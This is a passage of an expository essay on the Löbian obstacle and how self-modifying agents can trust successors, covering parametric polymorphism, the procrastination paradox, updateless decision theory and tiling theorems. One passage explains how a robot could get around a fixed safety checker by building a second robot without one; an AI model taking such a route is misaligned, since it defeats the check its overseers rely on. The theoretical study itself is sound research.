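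An agent can know that a proof exists and still be unable to act on its conclusion. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it, using the same proof system. When the assistant reports that it has proved the sentence the machine was waiting for, the machine cannot act until it has fetched the proof and checked it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. The same problem arises with the machine's own proofs. If it finds a short proof that some astronomically long proof exists, it cannot act on the conclusion until it has written out the long one.

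The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent once they contain sentences that refer to themselves. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this inconsistency.

### Losing a level with each generation

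A theory can prove that a weaker theory is sound. Let PA+1 be Peano arithmetic with the added axioms that whatever PA proves is true, and let PA+2 add the same guarantee for PA+1. Three generations of robots could then go as follows:

- The first robot reasons in PA+2. It can approve a successor that acts on proofs in PA+1, because its axioms guarantee that those proofs are right.
- The second robot reasons in PA+1, so it can approve a successor that acts on proofs in PA.
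- The third robot reasons in PA. It cannot approve a successor that acts on proofs in PA, so it must either stop building successors or build one with a theory weaker than PA.

Each robot can also prove less than the one before it. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new heads after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whichever heads they cut. PA can prove this for any given height of hydra, but not for all heights at once. PA+1 can prove it for all heights, because it proves that PA has a proof for each height and that those proofs are right. If the safety of a sorting routine depended on a fact like this, the first two robots could use the routine but the third could not.

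Starting with a stronger theory only delays the descent to PA. A robot that starts with PA+100 has a hundred handovers before it reaches PA. A robot could start with a theory that contains every finite level, sometimes written PA+ω, but its successor would still have to use PA+$n$ for some number $n$, and the level would then fall with each handover until it reached PA. The same is true of any larger infinite starting point, because every descending sequence of ordinals (the numbers mathematicians use to count past infinity) ends.

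### An infinite chain of theories

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first way around the obstacle is an infinite sequence of theories $T_0, T_1, T_2,\dots$ in which each theory's axioms guarantee the reliability of the next. The first robot uses $T_0$, its successor uses $T_1$, and so on. Every theory includes $T$, so no robot reasons in anything weaker than $T$.

The simplest version fails. If every $T_n$ has the axiom "whatever $T_{n+1}$ proves is true", then raising every index by one turns any proof in $T_0$ into a proof in $T_1$, so $T_1$ proves whatever $T_0$ proves. $T_0$ can prove this, and it has the axiom that whatever $T_1$ proves is true. It therefore proves its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

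The repair puts a condition on each guarantee:

$$\psi(n) \to \bigl(\text{whatever } T_{n+1} \text{ proves is true}\bigr).$$

Here $\psi(n)$ means "the number $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is a standard axiom system for set theory, much stronger than PA. For any particular $n$, a robot can verify $\psi(n)$ by checking the number, so it can use the guarantee when its turn comes. But if $T$ is PA, it cannot prove $\psi(n)$ for all $n$ at once, since that would amount to proving ZF consistent. So $T_0$ can no longer prove that raising the indices always works, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show that the theories are consistent.

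The drawback is that the robot falsely believes ZF contains a contradiction. If $\psi(n)$ held for every $n$, the index-raising argument would go through and $T_0$ would be inconsistent. This reasoning can be formalized in $T_0$, so $T_0$ proves that $\psi(n)$ fails for some $n$, which means that ZF contains a contradiction. The robot would therefore expect a program that searches for contradictions in ZF to find one eventually. This belief probably doesn't matter for delivering parcels, but a designer could reasonably worry about an agent that needs a false belief to trust its successors.

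### Parametric polymorphism

The other escape in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper lets every generation use the same theory. It adds a symbol $\kappa$, which stands for some whole number that the theory never specifies. The new axioms have the form:

$$\text{if } \kappa>0 \text{ and } T_\kappa \text{ proves } \varphi, \text{ then } \varphi \text{ holds with } \kappa-1 \text{ in place of } \kappa.$$

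This is consistent, which can be shown by induction on $\kappa$. When $\kappa = 0$, the axioms require nothing, so they are true. If everything $T_\kappa$ proves is true when $\kappa = n$, the axioms are also true when $\kappa = n+1$. They are therefore true for every whole number.

Suppose each robot takes an action only if it proves that no parcel will be damaged in the next $\kappa$ steps. P wants to switch on a successor that uses the same rule and the same theory. If $\kappa$ is 0, there are no steps to check. If $\kappa$ is positive, the successor will act only on a proof of safety for $\kappa$ steps, and the axiom lets P conclude from this that the successor's action will be safe for $\kappa-1$ steps. Switching the successor on takes one harmless step, so P has the proof of safety for $\kappa$ steps that it needs. P can therefore approve the successor, and the successor can approve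 another in the same way.

Since $\kappa$ can be arbitrarily large, people outside the system can see that the whole line is safe for any number of steps. The meaning of $\kappa$ for the robot is harder to explain, because the robot has goals about the next $\kappa$ steps but does not know whether $\kappa$ is zero or a trillion. The method also works only for goals of a suitable form, as the procrastination paradox shows.

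### Acting on what is assertible

One way to address some of the paradoxes is to let the machine act on a proof that $A$ is provable, as well as on a proof of $A$. Weaver shows that this works for the theorem-proving assistant, but not for every case. The machine might prove "either $A$ is true or $A$ is provable" without proving either half. It ought to be able to act on this, but neither rule allows it to.

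Weaver adds a new predicate, "is assertible", meaning roughly that a statement has a perfect justification. The machine may infer from $A$ that $A$ is assertible, but the axioms don't include the general principle that whatever is assertible is true. Weaver's system proves that all of its own theorems are assertible, and it avoids inconsistency partly because it lacks the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility. Weaver also gives the machine a new rule that if a sentence would permit an action, the statement that the sentence is assertible permits it too. In the example, each half of "either $A$ is true or $A$ is provable" implies that $A$ is assertible, so the machine can act.

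This works for a machine acting on a particular conclusion, but a machine that hands over control needs a general guarantee about every conclusion its successor might reach. For this, Weaver also relies on numbers with no definite value. Each agent must prove that its action makes the goal assertible a certain number of times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that…"), and each successor's number is one smaller. The construction resembles parametric polymorphism in this respect. Weaver doubts that the problem has any standard solution as posed.

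### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

An agent that assigns probabilities to statements can have some confidence in itself without proving its own soundness. Paul Christiano and others devised a probabilistic logic in which an agent can know its own probabilities to any finite precision. If it gives a sentence $\varphi$ a probability strictly between $a$ and $b$, it is certain that this probability lies between $a$ and $b$.

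A sentence $L$ that means "the agent gives $L$ a probability below 1/2" shows why the logic doesn't let the agent know its own probabilities exactly. If the agent knew that it gave $L$ a probability of 0.4, it would be certain that $L$ was true and would have to give it 1. If it knew that it gave $L$ 0.6, it would be certain that $L$ was false and would have to give it 0. The only consistent probability is exactly 1/2. The agent knows that the probability is within a billionth of 1/2, but it cannot be sure whether it is below, above or equal to 1/2.

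This is a more natural form of self-knowledge than believing that ZF is inconsistent. The logic is not yet an agent, though, and *Vingean Reflection*, a write-up of open problems from a MIRI workshop, said it was unknown whether the logic overcomes the Löbian obstacle.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests replacing proof with a *heuristic estimator*, which revises an estimate as it receives arguments that fall short of proof. If the estimator is given an argument that a good argument exists for some quantity being large, it should be able to raise its estimate without being given the second argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but nobody has a clear enough picture of such an estimator to check.

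### The procrastination paradox

An agent that trusts its successors too easily can leave a task to them forever. Suppose a button must be pressed at some time, and it doesn't matter when. Each day a new agent takes over, with no last day. Each agent may press the button or leave it, and it acts only if it can prove that someone will press the button eventually. An agent could reason as follows:

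1. Tomorrow's agent will act only if it has proved that someone will press the button.
2. Whatever tomorrow's agent proves is true.
3. So someone will press the button, whether or not I press it today.
4. So I may leave it.

Every agent can reason this way, so each handover looks safe but no agent ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares show that, in their model, a naive attempt to make an agent trust its later selves can lead to this mistake. *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes the general dilemma that the strongest remedies for the obstacle lead to inconsistency, while weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination.

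The same thing can happen with probabilities. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers agents that can ask an oracle for the probability that any later agent presses the button. Agent $i$ must press if that probability is below 1, and otherwise may press or not. Suppose the probability that agent $i$ or a later agent presses were below 1. Then the probability that a later agent presses would also be below 1, so agent $i$ would have to press, which contradicts the assumption. Every agent must therefore be certain that it or a later agent will press. Yet the oracle can consistently answer 1 even if no agent ever presses.

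The paradox needs an infinite future. If there is a last day, the last agent cannot pass the task on, so it must press the button, and its predecessor can correctly rely on it to do so. A preference for earlier presses may also help. If a press today is worth 1 and each day's delay reduces the remaining value by a tenth, leaving the button until tomorrow is worth at most 0.9, so an agent that maximises utility has a reason to press now. A commenter on the oracle post thought that infinite problems like this were too unlikely to worry about. The usual reply is that a person sees immediately that they should press the button, so a theory that does not yield this conclusion lacks part of good reasoning.

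Parametric polymorphism avoids the paradox. An agent that has to prove that someone will press the button within $\kappa$ steps must also cover the case $\kappa = 0$, where no steps remain and the axiom guarantees nothing, so it has to press the button itself. Agents that use the infinite chain of theories do procrastinate, but agents that use a modified version called the consistency waterfall do not.

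### Trusting oneself, one's notes and one's copies

After some designs passed these two tests, researchers looked for harder ones. *Vingean Reflection* describes several, which are relevant to how an agent treats its past, its future and its copies.

In the *AI suicide problem*, an agent with a strict safety rule examines its own code and cannot prove that it will be safe if it keeps running, so it prefers to shut itself down. An agent using an infinite chain of theories can rewrite itself to use the next theory instead of shutting down, but it would have to do so every time it examined its code. Parametric polymorphism lets the agent keep its program unchanged. Yudkowsky objected that this passes the test only technically, since the agent trusts its later self only because the passage of time changes it in the right way.

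The *notebook problem* concerns whether an agent can trust its own past proofs. A robot that has run out of memory proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it can infer that it once proved the theorem but, because of the Löbian obstacle, can't infer that the theorem is true. Weaver's idea is that the robot can act on the knowledge that the theorem is provable as it would act on the theorem itself, which solves the problem at least for choosing actions.

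In the *imitation problem*, P faces a hard decision and sees its exact copy, candidate (a), settle the same decision. P can prove that (a) takes only provably safe actions, so copying (a)'s choice would save P a lot of computing. But none of the designs the write-up discusses lets P do this. Parametric polymorphism lets P trust a copy about later decisions, but not about the one P faces now.

| Design | Can approve successors | Avoids procrastination | Can leave its code unchanged | Can imitate an exact copy |
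|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite chain of theories | yes | no | no | no |
| Consistency waterfall | yes | yes | no | no |
| Parametric polymorphism | yes | yes | yes | no |

It is unclear whether an agent should always be able to imitate a copy. A reader pointed out that someone could tell the agent "you are about to take action $a$". If the agent then reasoned that it takes only safe actions, it would take $a$, whatever $a$ was. The author added the condition that the copy must have made the decision on its own, or at least that the chain of imitators must lead back to one that did. The button problem violates the same requirement that some agent must do the work itself.

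### Does the obstacle matter for real systems?

Critics with experience of program verification have argued that the obstacle depends on an unrealistic way of building agents. Suppose P is replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one. It can prove that both routines always give the same output, and the proof does not refer to the soundness of $T$. P can also restrict itself to rewrites that are easy to verify. Others have proposed testing successors in simulation, which needs no proofs.

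Defenders of the research reply that these methods cover only changes whose details the agent understands. P might build a system that builds another, and so on for a million generations, using design principles that P couldn't follow. Since P can't verify the millionth system in detail, it has to reason that every system in the chain builds only safe successors because that system checks them properly. The defenders add that the critics also use this reasoning. When people say that a robot is safe because it accepts only rewrites with a proof of safety, they assume the proofs are right, and the robot can't make the same assumption about itself.

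The critics are right that many useful rewrites never meet the obstacle, but the defenders have identified a real gap between what people can conclude about a proof-based agent and what the agent can conclude about itself. The gap matters in practice only if someone wants near-certainty about long lines of successors and expects to get it by formal proof. According to MIRI's summary of their 2015 report, even Fallenstein and Soares consider it unlikely that real agents will base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but they defend the work as the best available model of abstract reasoning about successors. Some researchers have since moved to probabilistic accounts of trust, including the tiling theorems Demski and colleagues published in 2025.

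One practical proposal is to keep a top level that no rewrite can change. Weaver suggests limiting the second agent to proving theorems, or restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. For example, P might have a small checker between its planner and its motors. The planner can change in any way, but the checker lets a motor command through only with a proof that the command is safe. Nobody has to approve a new planner's actions in advance, because the checker examines each one when it comes up.

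The engineers can trust the checker because they are outside $T$. But the robot can never improve the checker, even if the checker's logic is too weak or it takes too long. An embedded agent can also get around a fixed part without touching it. P could use its arms to build a second robot that has no checker. The checker would have to judge the motor commands that build this robot. To approve a robot that reasons for itself, it would need general trust in that robot's reasoning, so the obstacle returns. Refusing all such commands would be safer, but P could then never build a successor of this kind.

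*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working system in which a program can change the rules of its own interpreter, the program that runs it. A person, a search procedure or a language model proposes a change along with a proof, and a *gate* admits the change only if the proof checker Lean accepts the proof. One such change gives meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that "(2 3 4)" multiplies the three numbers and returns 24. The gate admits this change because ordinary expressions such as "(+ 1 2)" keep their values. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

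The gate's rules can also change, but only through another gate one level up. This is more flexible than a single fixed checker, and it shows that a system can modify itself extensively under proof without facing the Löbian obstacle, because each proof concerns a specific change and a specific property. But people still take the underlying proof checker on trust. The system would face the obstacle if it had to prove a different checker of the same strength sound before switching to it.

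### Which of the robot's candidates would pass

Under Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's rule, without a workaround for the Löbian obstacle, P can't approve even its exact copy (a) or its rewritten version (b) by appealing to the proofs they will use. P can prove that (b) behaves exactly as P does, but it has no proof that its own behaviour will achieve the goal. A Gödel machine can approve (b) more easily because it only has to compare (b) with the present program. If (b) gives the same outputs sooner, the machine can switch. If (b) is no better, the machine can switch only under Schmidhuber's relaxed version of his rule, which accepts changes that do no harm.

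With parametric polymorphism and a goal that can be stated in terms of the next $\kappa$ steps, P can approve (a), (b) and (c) as successors, provided that (c) also acts only on proofs in the same theory. If (c) plans better because it uses a stronger theory, P cannot approve it this way, because P's theory cannot prove that the stronger one is sound. P might then have to reject the best available planner.

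Candidate (d), the robot with false memories, should fail because its proofs, though they may be valid, start from things that never happened. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's extension to agents with sensors makes this explicit by requiring the parent to prove that its successor will believe a sensor reading only if the sensor really gave it. P cannot prove that about (d) if P's description of (d) is accurate. Candidate (f), the version with the flipped sign, fails because it acts on proofs that parcels will be late.

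The strangers' program (e) passes if P can read its code and prove that it will act only on sound proofs that the parcels will arrive on time. Without such a proof, (e) fails even if it has a perfect ten-year record. P's rule does not depend on who wrote a program, how much code it shares with P or whether it remembers being P. A proof that (e) will achieve the goal is enough for P to hand over the warehouse, but it does not establish whether (e) is in any sense the same agent.

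## Updateless agents that have no reason to rewrite themselves

An agent that maximises expected utility can approve a successor without proving it safe. The agent compares the utility it expects from leaving the successor alone with the utility it expects from changing it, and trusts the successor if no available change looks better. It can judge its own later self in the same way. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) sometimes fails this test, because it expects to do better by becoming a different kind of agent.

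### Why a CDT agent would rewrite itself

The standard example is *Newcomb's problem*. A predictor named Omega sets two boxes in front of an agent, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

Under CDT the agent takes both boxes, because its choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box and taking both brings $1,000 more either way. Omega foresees this, so the agent leaves with $1,000. Under evidential decision theory (EDT) the agent takes only the opaque box and leaves with $1,000,000. If Omega's predictions are right with probability $q$, one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000q$ and two boxes are worth $1{,}000{,}000(1-q)+1{,}000$, so under EDT one box is better whenever $q$ is above 50.05%, which is barely better than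 chance.

Suppose the CDT agent hears about the game a day before Omega examines its program. If it rewrites itself to take one box, the rewrite causes Omega to find a one-boxing program and fill the box. By CDT's own standard, the rewrite is worth $999,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one box before the prediction should do so. He adds that the commitment turns one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. On this view, CDT can be right about the later choice even though it recommends removing that choice in advance. This is a fair defence of CDT as a theory of single acts, but it is less useful to someone programming a robot that can edit itself, since the robot will soon replace CDT with another decision procedure.

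Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the successor that a CDT agent would write. The successor takes one box if Omega based its prediction on the successor's code. If Omega examined only the original CDT agent and worked out what successor it would write, the successor takes both boxes, because the original agent could not causally influence that examination. Any agents the successor builds use the same cutoff, the moment when the CDT agent wrote the successor.

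The same thing happens with copies. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* considers an agent that will play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Before the copying, a CDT agent rewrites itself to cooperate, since the rewrite will affect both players. After the copying, each player still has the same goals but treats the other's program as fixed, so it leaves its own program alone and both defect.

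A CDT agent may even pay to avoid an improvement. In the paper's blackmail case, a researcher who holds the agent's original source code can release a virus that costs both of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident of being paid. A patch that made the agent refuse would protect it, because the researcher could foresee the patch. But the agent believes it cannot influence a prediction made from its old code. If it is certain that the predicted agent avoids the patch, it expects blackmail whatever it does. It would then pay up to $49 million to stay unpatched, because it would lose $100 million to the blackmail instead of $150 million to the virus. So a designer cannot start with CDT and rely on the agent to repair itself.

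### Choosing by the prior

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) removes the motive for self-modification because the agent already does at each point what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) modeled the world as a program that runs the agent's decision algorithm in one or more places. When the agent receives an input, it considers how the whole program would run for each output its algorithm might return. A different output would change every place where the algorithm runs on that input. In Newcomb's problem, this includes Omega's prediction, so the agent takes one box, whichever version of its code Omega examined, as long as it can tell that the prediction depends on its algorithm.

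*Counterfactual mugging* is the case that separates UDT from both CDT and EDT. Nesov (2009) posed it with stakes of $100 and $10,000, and Demski and colleagues use smaller sums. In their version, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin has come up heads.

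Paying now looks like a pure loss. But the policy of paying has an expected value of

$$\tfrac12(-10)+\tfrac12(100)=45,$$

and the policy of refusing is worth 0. CDT and EDT both tell the agent to refuse once it has seen heads. Both would have told it to commit to paying if it had been asked early enough. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, an EDT agent would commit at any time before it sees the coin, and a CDT agent only before Omega scans it to make the prediction. Each therefore has a reason to rewrite itself. A UDT agent pays without any rewriting, because it still evaluates the payment by its *prior*, in which heads and tails are equally likely.

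An updateless agent still takes evidence into account. In one of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white ones. If the first ball is red, the best policy gives the next one a 4/9 chance of being red, just as Bayes' rule would. What the agent predicts after drawing a red ball affects its score only in the cases where it drew one, so the other cases don't affect which prediction is best. In counterfactual mugging, the other cases do matter, because Omega's payment on tails depends on what the agent does on heads.

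Several people have found it hard to accept that an agent should pay for the sake of a coin-toss outcome that it knows did not happen. A commenter on Nesov's post objected by describing No-mega, who rewards only those who would have refused Omega. With the smaller sums, suppose that No-mega turns up with probability $p$ and pays $100 to refusers, and otherwise Omega turns up. Paying is then the better policy if $45(1-p)>100p$, that is, if $p$ is below 9/29, or about 31%. The UDT agent follows this calculation even after Omega has appeared. Its decisions are therefore only as good as its prior, which is a serious problem for agents that start with poor beliefs.

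Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend a close relative of UDT in which the agent asks which output of its own decision function would bring the best outcome. They judge theories by how much utility their followers obtain. Schwarz discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see the million in the box, and the theory treats what it sees as irrelevant. Someone who thinks rational choice means doing the best one can in one's actual situation will not be persuaded by the fact that one-boxers end up richer. But whether or not it is rational to leave the $1,000 behind, an agent that already acts as it would have committed to act gains nothing by modifying itself to make that commitment.

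### UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

Dai's first version, now known as UDT 1.0, picks an action separately for each observation $o$:

$$\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[u\mid \pi^*(o)=a\bigr].$$

Here $p$ is the prior, $u$ is utility, and $\pi^*$ is the agent's own symbol for its policy, so "$\pi^*(o)=a$" means "I do $a$ when I observe $o$". An EDT agent would use the same formula with probabilities updated on $o$.

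UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. In Demski and colleagues' example, an agent chooses between a red button and a green one. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and has it choose again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each.

Suppose the agent thinks that its other instance presses red with probability $q$, whatever it does. Red is then worth $5q$ and green is worth $10(1-q)$, so it presses red if $q$ is above 2/3. Both instances can reason this way and end up with $5. This problem arises only if the agent is told which try it is on. Otherwise, both instances would have the same observation, a single choice would determine both presses, and UDT 1.0 would press green.

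UDT 1.1 avoids the trap by choosing the whole policy at once:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[u\mid \pi^*=\pi\bigr].$$

UDT 1.1 compares four policies for the two tries, finds that green-green gives the best result, and presses green. It can also coordinate machines that need to act differently. Suppose two machines labeled 1 and 2 run the warehouse robot's program P and need to take different aisles. UDT 1.1 can choose the policy "1 goes north, 2 goes south". Under UDT 1.0, each machine might find the aisles equally good and break the tie in the same way.

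An updateless agent needs a lot of calculation to choose its policy. A robot with three possible actions and 100 possible observations has $3^{100}$ policies to compare, about $5\times10^{47}$. Demski and colleagues regard choosing every response in one big computation as infeasible for a powerful agent, which has to do new work when it meets a new situation.

### Self-modification as a change of policy

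Updateless decision theory (UDT) seems designed to make commitments unnecessary, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published theorem showing that it *tiles*, meaning that an agent using it has no motive to give it up. Their 2025 paper gives three such theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

They break a policy into *policy-points*, each a pair of an observation and the action taken on it. A self-modifying action forces certain policy-points, and it has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, the counterpart of a robot altering its circuits with a soldering iron is the robot pretending to do so.

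Suppose that at closing time P can install a rule that makes it brake at the icy corner the next morning. We can describe the same outward behaviour without any modification if P only appears to install the rule but still brakes in the morning. Replacing every modification in a policy $\pi$ this way gives its *effective policy*, $\text{eff}(\pi)$.

This requires that no two modifications force different actions at the same point, that no chain of modifications loops forever, and that no action changes what the agent did earlier. Modifications must also be certain to work, so the model does not cover a rewrite that might fail halfway.

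### Three theorems

The first theorem needs one assumption, *Policy Fairness*, which is that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. In a fair world, an agent can lose utility for walking east, but not for being written in C++. The assumption rules out the Simpleton Gambit, which rewards a robot for the contents of its memory chip. It also rules out worlds where other agents cooperate only with certain kinds of code, and any benefit from reaching the same actions with less computation.

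**Theorem 1.** *Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.* Any policy that includes modifications has an effective policy that contains none and behaves identically, so by fairness the two are worth the same.

The proof is sound but shows little about trust. UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy in one calculation, so no agent-moment has to rely on another whose choice it doesn't know. Demski and colleagues want a result consistent with the Vingean principle that an agent must be able to trust choices it cannot predict. UDT 1.0 is better suited to such a result because it makes each choice separately.

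The second theorem adds a condition called *Policy Coordination*. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, on its own, must also look at least as good as the action the agent would have chosen. This excludes the agent that expects itself to press red, because green on its own looks worse to that agent even though green-green is the better policy.

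**Theorem 2.** *If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination both hold, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.* Suppose the agent did strictly prefer a modification at some observation. Policy Fairness implies that its effective policy is worth as much as its actual policy. Policy Coordination then implies that the effective policy's action at that observation looks at least as good as the modification. That action modifies nothing, so the agent has an option without self-modification that looks at least as good, which contradicts the supposition.

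Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this either. The agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, not because of how it makes them. Their third theorem replaces that assumption and Policy Fairness with five narrower assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Installing a rule is worth as much as pretending to install it and then acting as it dictates | A device that pays P for having the rule in memory |
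| Limited Self-Modification | Each modification fixes one action, at one other observation, and that action is not itself a modification | Replacing P's planner in one step |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | "Whatever my calculation picks" is worth at least as much as the best action it could pick | A robot that is unsure of the result of its calculation and expects to lose by it |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the action it will find best at one observation, judged alone, also belongs to the best pair of actions | A robot that expects to press red |
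| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will take the action its formula ranks highest | Hardware faults and random exploration |

**Theorem 3.** *Under these five assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action.* Suppose that tonight P can install the rule "take the north aisle if the floor is wet tomorrow".

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, installing the rule is worth the same as pretending to install it and taking the north aisle on the wet floor anyway.
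2. That cannot be worth more than the best pair of actions, one for tonight and one for the wet floor, in which tonight's action modifies nothing.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, P can replace the wet-floor action in that pair with the description "whatever my calculation of the best pair picks" without lowering the expected utility.
4. By Action Coordination, this is the same action as "whatever looks best on the wet floor, judged alone".
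5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, P is already certain that it will do whatever looks best. The description therefore adds no information and drops out.

This leaves the value of the best action tonight that modifies nothing, so P has no reason to install the rule. P reasoned from a general fact about how it decides, without needing to know which aisle it would take tomorrow. A proof-based agent had great difficulty reaching this kind of trust.

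The argument depends mainly on Faith in Joint Argmax. Suppose that, by P's probabilities, the north aisle is worth 8 parcels and the south aisle 5, but P is only 80% sure that tomorrow's calculation will pick north. It then expects "whatever my calculation picks" to bring $0.8\times8+0.2\times5=7.4$ parcels. Forcing the north aisle tonight is worth 8, so P installs the rule. The assumption rules this out by requiring P to value the unknown choice at 8 or more, even though P may not know what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is, and they concede that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

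The limit to one policy-point also matters. Suppose the button game has three presses and pays $10 for three greens, $5 for three reds and nothing otherwise. An agent that expects to press red every time gains nothing by pressing green and fixing one other press at green, since the third would still be red. It would gain by fixing both of the others. Checking pairs of actions does not reveal this better option, so without the limit the agent could have a good reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues expect that the limit can be relaxed a good deal, but not removed for agents that learn, because an agent never observes all the consequences of a permanent change.

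An appendix proves a variant of the theorem which assumes that knowing one action never changes which other action is best. This condition is much stronger than Action Coordination because it rules out the button game altogether, while Action Coordination rules out only agents that expect to press red.

All three theorems rule out only a *strict* preference for self-modification, so an agent that is indifferent may still modify itself. The third also uses expectations conditional on actions that the agent may not take, which makes sense only while the agent is unsure what it will do. An agent certain of its action would again face the five-and-ten problem.

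### What happens to Löb's theorem

None of these proofs runs into the Löbian obstacle. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Peano arithmetic can prove "if 1 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 1 + 2 = 5" only if it can prove that 1 + 2 = 5. But a probabilistic reasoner can accept "if I assign 1 + 2 = 5 a probability of at least 90%, then 1 + 2 = 5" without accepting that 1 + 2 = 5.

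An agent that can prove 1 + 2 ≠ 5 can also prove that it gives this statement a probability above 90%. If it knows that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that it gives 1 + 2 = 5 less than 10%. The "if" part of the new conditional is then provably false, so the agent can prove the conditional without proving that 1 + 2 = 5. The probabilistic counterpart of Löb's theorem is therefore false.

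In Christiano's probabilistic logic, an agent never knows its own probabilities exactly. If it gives a statement a probability of exactly 90%, it can be sure only that the probability is at least some number slightly below 90%. This small loss of precision blocks the usual proof of Löb's theorem at the step where the system proves that it has proved something.

Armstrong's observation removes an objection to self-trust but gives no reason for it. The counterexample concerns statements that the agent can already refute, whereas a robot judging a successor must deal with statements it can neither prove nor refute, and being 90% sure of such a statement does not make it true. The observation explains why a positive theorem might be possible, but in Theorem 3 the trust comes from the five assumptions. The proof also has the agent take expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's framework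 could make that consistent, but nobody could compute with the framework.

### Uncertainty about one's own calculations

The missing part is a theory of an agent that does not yet know the results of its own calculations. Ordinary probability theory does not provide one, because it requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows. Many researchers call this kind of ignorance *logical uncertainty*, though Demski and colleagues prefer *computational uncertainty*.

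Their starting point is *logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and others introduced in 2016. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, a logical inductor sets a price for each arithmetical sentence every day, as if the sentences were stocks, while a deductive process slowly proves more theorems. The price serves as a probability, so an agent can use the price of the sentence "this unfamiliar program will cooperate" as its degree of confidence before anyone has found a proof.

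The standard argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is bound to lose money. This assumes that the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor. A bookmaker who has finished a long calculation can always take money from someone who hasn't, so requiring immunity to every such bet is too strict. Logical induction assigns prices to sentences and requires only that those prices can't be exploited by strategies that are simple to describe and quick to compute. Suppose the sentences in some easily generated list are all true but have long proofs. If their prices stayed well below 1, a trader could make unlimited money by buying them, so the prices have to approach 1, often well before the proofs are found.

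Logical induction gives the agent reasonable beliefs about its own future calculations, which Faith in Joint Argmax took for granted. But combining it with UDT raises new difficulties, the most basic being that a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. UDT tells an agent to do what it would have committed to at the start, so this agent would follow commitments based on those early prices, before it had done any reasoning.

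Demski and colleagues suggest that the agent should act as if it had updated unless it has good reason not to. They illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging in which the agent sees some practice tosses of a coin with unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. After seeing 29 heads in 30 tosses, the agent puts the chance of heads on the next toss at about 94%. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after those tosses, the agent should refuse to pay, because paying is worthwhile only if the chance of heads is below 10/11, or about 91%. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay, because the coin was fair on average. The agent should update on exactly the evidence that Omega updates on. Nobody has worked out how to make a logical inductor treat the results of its own computations in this way.

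It is also unclear what counts as an observation, because an agent's beliefs change when it thinks for longer, even if it has seen nothing new. One could treat the inductor's full list of prices as the observation, but a sentence stating the whole list is far longer than any sentence on the list, so the inductor has no meaningful price for that sentence.

Sam Eisenstat proposed a repair called Bayesian logical induction, which adds prices for these very long sentences so that each day's change in prices becomes a Bayesian update. Today's price for a sentence must equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by their probabilities. If a sentence's price is 0.6 today and can only be 0.9 or 0.3 tomorrow, the two must be equally likely. The repair is incomplete, because an inductor can also satisfy the rule by assigning probability 1 to tomorrow's prices equalling today's. It would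 then have assigned probability zero to any change that actually occurs.

Demski and Martín Soto had earlier built a version of UDT on logical induction with some extra conditions. According to the 2025 paper, this version was not very good, and it led to no tiling theorem. The paper conjectures that further conditions would be enough, such as requiring the expected values of two quantities to add up to the expected value of their sum, but this was still unproven as of March 2025.

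### Which candidates the robot can trust

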